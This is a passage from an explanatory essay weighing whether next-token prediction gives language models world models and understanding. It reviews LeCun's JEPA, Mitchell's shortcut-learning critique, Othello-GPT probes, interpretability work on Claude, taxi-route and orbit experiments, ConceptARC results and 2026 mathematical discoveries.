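LeCun gave up on predicting every detail because of video. An LLM can list a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list one for every possible video frame. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Prediction is still possible if it is done in small pieces. LLMs predict a page of text one token at a time, although the number of possible pages is also astronomical, and OpenAI's 2020 network learned useful features by predicting images one pixel at a time. LeCun's stronger argument is that most details of a video, such as the exact movement of leaves, can't be predicted from what came before, so a network that has to predict them wastes resources.

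LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the present observation into a list of numbers that describes it abstractly, and does the same with a later observation. A predictor network then predicts the later description from the earlier one. For planning, it would also receive the action taken in between. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the predicted description and the actual one. The encoder can therefore leave out whatever is unpredictable, just as the gas law relates pressure to temperature and ignores the paths of single molecules. The main danger is collapse, in which the encoder gives every observation the same description, making the predictions perfect but useless. JEPAs need an extra term in the loss to prevent this.

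Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compared JEPAs directly with next-token prediction. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealized conditions, separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation except for a rotation. The main condition is that training pairs observations in the same way for both kinds of data, for example two photographs of one scene and two descriptions of one scene. Next-token prediction instead pairs the start of a document with its continuation. Balestriero and LeCun argue that, because the two share an author and a style, the network uses part of its representation to encode wording, which has no counterpart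 in images.

To test this, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used DINOv2, a vision network trained only on images, to find the ten most similar pictures, and a text network to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the average overlap between the two lists.

| Text network | Weights | Average overlap out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, pairing texts about the same picture | 109 million | 1.84 |
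| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 1.11 |
| JEPA, pairing altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B, an LLM | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Chance | – | 0.1 |

On the same body of text, the JEPA matched the score of next-token prediction with 21.6 million training samples instead of 900 million. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun gave a next-token network two consecutive captions of each picture, and its score hardly changed. Pairing texts that describe the same scene therefore helped little unless the training objective used the pairing.

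The main limitation is that the JEPA needs texts already matched to the same scene. An image-captioning program wrote two of the three texts for each picture, so the JEPA benefited indirectly from a system with access to the images. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with a paraphrase of the original text in a smaller run, the overlap fell from 1.07 to 0.60. This reliance on captions undermines the comparison with the large LLMs, which also date from 2024, but not the comparison between training methods on identical texts. They also tuned the settings only for the JEPA. One of its four full-scale runs scored only 1.21, but the average of all four, 1.68, beat every LLM they tested.

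The paper is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn representations that agree with vision. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because the score measures which captions a network treats as similar, and a network could score well without being able to answer a question about any of them. The JEPAs also had no separate predictor and no actions, so the experiments did not test LeCun's claim about planning. Part of the result supports Sutskever, since LLMs scored about fifteen times chance when compared with a network that had only seen images, as one would expect if text is a projection of the world.

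### Mitchell on shortcuts

Mitchell's case starts from shortcut learning, in which a network gets right answers from an accidental feature of the data. In 2018, Stanford dermatologists noticed that a network for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so the ruler was a clue. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of the malignant lesions had a ruler beside them and only 20% of the harmless ones did. A program that looked only for rulers would be right 80% of the time. But in a clinic that measured every lesion, it would call them all malignant.

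Mitchell and Krakauer describe a similar case with language. A test gave BERT, a Google language model from 2018, a short argument and asked which of two statements was consistent with it. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose that right for life. BERT had to choose between a statement that grand theft auto is a felony and one that it is not. It did nearly as well as people. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" were clues to the answer. When they changed the test to remove such clues, BERT did no better than chance.

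This shows that BERT took a shortcut, but not that a network would fail to learn the intended skill if there were no shortcut. Hinton and Sutskever can point to the variety of the training text. The ruler is useful in one collection of photographs, but a network that has to predict trillions of tokens on every subject gains little from any single shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer reply that very large models have "an unimaginable ability to encode such correlations", so they could store a great many shortcuts. They even think it possible that any test will contain enough such correlations for a model to score near-perfectly without humanlike understanding. That alone would mean no test score could refute their doubts, but they also ask for new tests and for methods that reveal the mechanism behind an answer, so experiments could still prove them wrong.

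### What Mitchell wants instead

Mitchell and Krakauer argue that human understanding rests on concepts, by which they mean mental models that include cause and effect. These models need little data and let people handle new cases, draw analogies and work out what would happen if something were different. Someone with a causal model of skin cancer knows that taking the ruler away does not make a tumour harmless. Their example from science is the move from Ptolemy, who predicted the planets' movements with circles upon circles, to Newton, who explained them with gravity. LeCun uses the same history to argue for abstract representations, so he and Mitchell largely agree on this point.

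One can object that text is full of causal knowledge. People write down what happened when they changed a recipe or a drug dose, and physics textbooks explain how a planet's orbit depends on the mass of its star. A network that learned to predict all this could pick up causal models without intervening in anything. But it could instead learn only how people usually talk about causes and still give the same answers to familiar questions, which is why Mitchell puts so much weight on new cases. Mitchell and Krakauer also admit that people do not always meet the standard for understanding that they propose, since critics have long said that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate without giving them conceptual understanding.

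Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of this approach to AI, rejects Hinton's view more flatly. According to The Decoder, he believes that systems trained on statistical prediction imitate the patterns of language without understanding causality or logic. If so, words could fit together as Hinton describes without the model understanding them. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

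Mitchell is less categorical than LeCun, who said at Brown that counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence was "complete BS" and who expects the industry to recognize the change of direction by early 2027. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that LLMs lacked the abilities that come with causal models, though larger ones had shown "limited sparks" of them. They suggest that AI research may have created new modes of understanding, suited to different problems as species are to different environments. LLMs would do best on problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people on those with little data but clear causes.

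In a March 2026 interview with Benjamin Riley, Mitchell discussed a test of AI that both of them used to like and now have mixed feelings about (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). An August interview in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), presented her view that AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do, along with her ideas for measuring machine cognition better. That view is compatible with AI understanding in some other way, a possibility she and Krakauer had left open.

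## What the experiments show

Researchers have trained small networks on prediction alone, using worlds simple enough for a program to compute every state, because nobody can list all the facts about the world that a chatbot's text describes.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) presented Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Since one move can change several squares, a list of past moves does not directly show who holds a given square.

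Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and trained a network to predict each move from the ones before it. Each token was the name of a square, such as "E3", and nothing in the data indicated that there was a board. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

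They then trained probes to read the board off the network's activity. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong. Mitchell (2025) writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not impress her, because a nonlinear probe might have worked out the board itself from a mere record of the moves.

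Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) answered this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by labelling the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. They did this because the network predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes classified 99.5% of the squares correctly, compared with about 35% for probes on a network with random weights.

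They also edited the network's representation of the board. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they pushed the network's activity in the direction that the probe associated with "mine", then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the edit, because they still fitted the original board, and 0.10 with it. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves, which a probe alone cannot show. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove these findings and failed, and she says she is still impressed by them.

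In 2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had created studied how the network works out the board and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell gives the example of a neuron that implements the rule that if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 become "yours". Such rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict one another, but together they almost always give the right board. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that in the second half of a game the network often computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty.

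Mitchell concluded in February 2025 that claims of abstract world models in LLMs were "not yet supported by strong evidence". She compared Othello-GPT's rules to Ptolemy's circles and objected that they could not easily be adapted to a 10-by-10 board. The second objection is a little unfair, because Othello-GPT has only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, so it could not name a move on the extra squares even if it had learned the rules of the game. But her main point stands, because training produced a long list of rules rather than the short program that Sutskever's ideal compressor would have found.

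Hinton and Sutskever can fairly reply that the list produces an accurate board, that the network uses this board, and that nobody told the network there was a board. This is a world model in the weaker sense of the term, and it came from prediction alone. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with larger language models, which also developed internal boards, and these were strikingly similar.

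### Looking inside deployed models

Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT as their example of keeping track of facts as they change, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, as their example of having a concept. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. It responded less strongly to other bridges. When the researchers forced this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. As with Othello-GPT, the edit shows that the model uses the representation. It doesn't show what text alone can teach, because Claude 3 Sonnet had also learned from images.

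Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for compact principles comes from "grokking". Some networks first memorize their training examples, seem to make no progress for a long time, and then suddenly start to get new examples right. The network usually becomes simpler then, as if one mechanism had replaced many stored answers. This is some of the best support for Sutskever's compression argument, though they stress that such mechanisms exist alongside heuristics and do not replace them everywhere.

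In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use, reached individual answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, it answered "Sacramento". In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activity for "rabbit" appeared before the model had written any of the second line, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

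In the rhyming example, Haiku selected a word for the end of the line in advance, and the rest of the line led up to it. This counts against the view that a network that writes one token at a time cannot look more than one token ahead. It is planning only in a modest sense, since it concerns words and not physical actions. Haiku had also been trained further after pretraining, so next-token prediction alone may not explain the result. The method gave a satisfactory explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

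### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Mitchell asked whether such models still work in new cases. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that the share of a model's moves that are legal is a poor test of this. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players continue until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the grid, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. A better test is to take two sequences of moves that lead to the same position and check whether the network allows the same continuations after both, as it should if it has a coherent model of the game.

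Vafa and colleagues applied this test to networks trained to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan, given its origin, destination and previous turns. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. Nearly all their turns were legal, and 97% of the first network's routes for new trips were the shortest possible. But when two routes led to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, the shortest-route network scored only 0.10 out of 1 for allowing the same continuations after both. The random-walk network scored 0.50.

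They then forced the taxi to make detours and counted how many routes remained valid.

| Turns replaced at random | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Vafa told Harvard that the model lacked "any kind of conception of Manhattan".

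That verdict was wrong for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same kind of network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activity at least nine times out of ten. When they edited the activity to move the taxi on this map, the network chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position in 93% of 200 tests. It never chose that turn without the edit.

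The errors came from the network losing track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the current position gets weak, the pattern for a different intersection can become the strongest. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

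However, the networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. In one with as many weights as the random-walk network, only 17% of the intersections passed the same reading test. Vafa and colleagues had seen a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed, although the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from. This matters for LLMs because people write with a purpose, so ordinary text is in one respect more like championship games than random moves. But internet text is also far more varied than any set of taxi routes, and we cannot tell from the experiments which of these differences matters more.

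The taxi experiments also give LeCun some support. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second task to next-token prediction, in which the network predicts its own next internal state. The idea is similar to LeCun's JEPA. When Beckmann and colleagues compared networks of the same size, they could read 95% of street connections off the network trained with the extra task, up from 82% without it. But the share of successful detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

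Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. These scores mainly show that a model can solve all the fully specified puzzles without being consistent. They don't show how consistent today's models are, because the LLMs tested date from 2024 or earlier.

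### From orbits to forces

Mitchell and Krakauer's standard for understanding was the step from Ptolemy's circles to Newton's gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly that. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had never seen.

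They then gave the network some further training to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the search recovered Newton's law.

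One objection is that learning about forces would have done little to improve the network's predictions. The simulated planets did not affect one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict their orbits, and a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection by simulating pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose movements do reveal their masses, and again got a wrong formula. But ellipses are also enough to predict how these pairs move, so learning about forces would still not have reduced the loss.

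I don't think the result refutes the compression argument, which is only that a network gains from learning what improves its predictions.

A network may therefore predict very well without learning the causes, if the causes don't help it predict. On Andreas's scale, this network resembles an orrery rather than a simulator. The experiment is weaker evidence about LLMs, which can learn Newton's law from textbooks.

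### Right answers and the ideas behind them

An LLM can also state a rule to explain its answer, and Mitchell's group used these rules to check whether correct answers were based on the right ideas. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as images or as numbers representing colours, while people saw images.

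| Solver | Correct, grids as numbers | Correct, grids as images | Correct answers based on an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | – | 73% | about 7% |

In the last column, the models received the grids as numbers and people saw them as images. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples by accident but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. It is the same kind of error as relying on the ruler in the skin-cancer photographs.

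The size of the gap between models and people is uncertain. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, people would have given such rules with about 26% of their correct answers, almost the same share as o3. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points. People also never saw the numbers that led the models to use shortcuts. With images, by contrast, o3's score understated its ability, because it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but solved only 29%.

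These models date from 2025. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The puzzles could not have been in the training data. They tested only models with downloadable weights, and these models are weaker than the best commercial ones. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right but solved all ten for only 23% of the puzzles.

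Occasional slips could explain part of that drop, since a solver who knew the rule but got one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. If the model's successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten grids for only about 1% of the puzzles. So it probably had a rule that worked for a fair number of puzzles and something less reliable for the rest. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the model's activity grouped puzzles by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the grids looked different. They have not yet shown that the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

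### The mathematical results of 2026

When a model solves a puzzle with a known answer, there is always some suspicion that it has seen something similar. Mathematical results from 2026 largely remove that suspicion. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

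The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to move each point of a space to another point. It held that if such a formula's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, so it never flattens the space locally, then another formula of the same kind can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

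These results count heavily against the view that LLMs merely retrieve what people have written, because nobody had written the answers. They are also hard to explain as a collection of shortcuts, which work only in familiar cases. Mitchell's doubts could still hold in a weaker form, because a system that is rarely right can succeed if a computer or a mathematician checks every attempt. With one chance in 1,000 per attempt, 5,000 independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time. But a system would need far more than luck to have even that chance at a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

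Like the Olympiad medals, the results are weaker evidence about prediction alone, because reinforcement learning also contributed to them. They also barely address LeCun's main objection, since a model can find a counterexample in algebra without being able to predict what happens when somebody pulls a tablecloth.
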